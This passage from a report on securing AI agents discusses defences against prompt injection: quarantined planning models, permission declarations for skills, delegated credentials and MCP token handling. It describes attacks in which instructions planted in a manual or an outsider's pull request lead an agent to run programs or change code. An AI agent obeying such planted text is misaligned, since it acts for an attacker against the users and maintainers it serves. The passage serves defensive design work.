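Other defences try to stop an agent from treating the text it reads as instructions. In one design, a planning model receives only the user's request. If the user asks for the tables in a supplier's manual to be put into a spreadsheet, the model sets three steps before the manual is opened: open the manual, extract the tables, and write the spreadsheet. A different model then reads the manual, but it has no tools and can return only the contents of tables. If the manual contains an instruction to run a program, the plan has no step that could carry it out.

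This catches hostile instructions in material that the agent should treat as data, even when nobody knows who wrote the text, but it doesn't catch false data. If somebody has changed a bank account number in the manual, the system will copy the wrong number into the spreadsheet, and a later payment may go to a thief. The design also works badly for tasks where the agent can't decide every step before reading the material, such as installing a machine's software by following the manual.

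Skills are harder still, because their text is supposed to be instructions. Labelling a skill as data would make it useless, but labelling it as instructions gives its author the influence that the skills study found. Each skill could instead declare the actions it needs when the user installs it, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. The agent could then follow the skill's text within those limits.

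Training a model to treat parts of its input differently still relies on the model to keep them separate, so it reduces failures but cannot guarantee that they won't happen. Wang and colleagues cite several defences of both kinds, and work by Zhan and colleagues on attacks that adapt to a defence and break it, but they did not test how well any of these defences protects agents that use skills.

### Credentials that name the person behind a request

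A delegated credential records which agent is acting and which person or program it is acting for. If one agent passes work to another, the record includes each link. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, in which cryptographic signatures show which agent started which, and organisations explicitly authorise dealings between their agents. It is an individual's proposal to the engineers who write internet standards, and they have not adopted it as a standard.

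Such a record would have addressed the fault in Google's repository. The comment would have carried a credential showing that the triage agent was acting on an outsider's pull request, and the check could have stopped the more powerful agents from starting. Lisichkin recommends the related but simpler measure of giving agents their own identities with limited permissions, instead of accounts with a collaborator's powers.

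A simple rule for using the record is to allow only actions that everyone in the chain may take. In a simplified version of the repository, the rule would work like this:

| | Comment | Add labels | Change code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | yes | no | no |
| Triage agent | yes | yes | no |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | yes |
| **Allowed for the whole chain** | **yes** | **no** | **no** |

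Limiting each agent to the requester's permissions stops the outsider from changing code through the coding agent, but it also stops the triage agent from labelling outsiders' proposals, which is its job. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. Limiting it to the customer's permissions would have protected the billing file but prevented the compiler from keeping its statistics. The system has to distinguish what an agent does in its own role from what it does at someone's request, and an agent that works from free text may not reliably tell them apart. Capabilities would help where the requester can supply the permission with the request.

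Such a record is easily lost in MCP. A server that calls another company's service must use a separate token, so that service can identify only the server unless the developers pass the user's identity along in some other way. The specification describes a server's temporary references, such as a shopping basket number, as names rather than capabilities, meaning that having the number does not grant access to the basket. A server with logged-in users should therefore check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket.

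Delegated credentials let a system detect when a different user is making a request, but not when the agent is following instructions written by someone else. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to summarise an outsider's pull request, and the text contains a planted instruction to change the code. If the agent follows it, the permission check allows the change because the credential correctly names the maintainer, who is allowed to change code.
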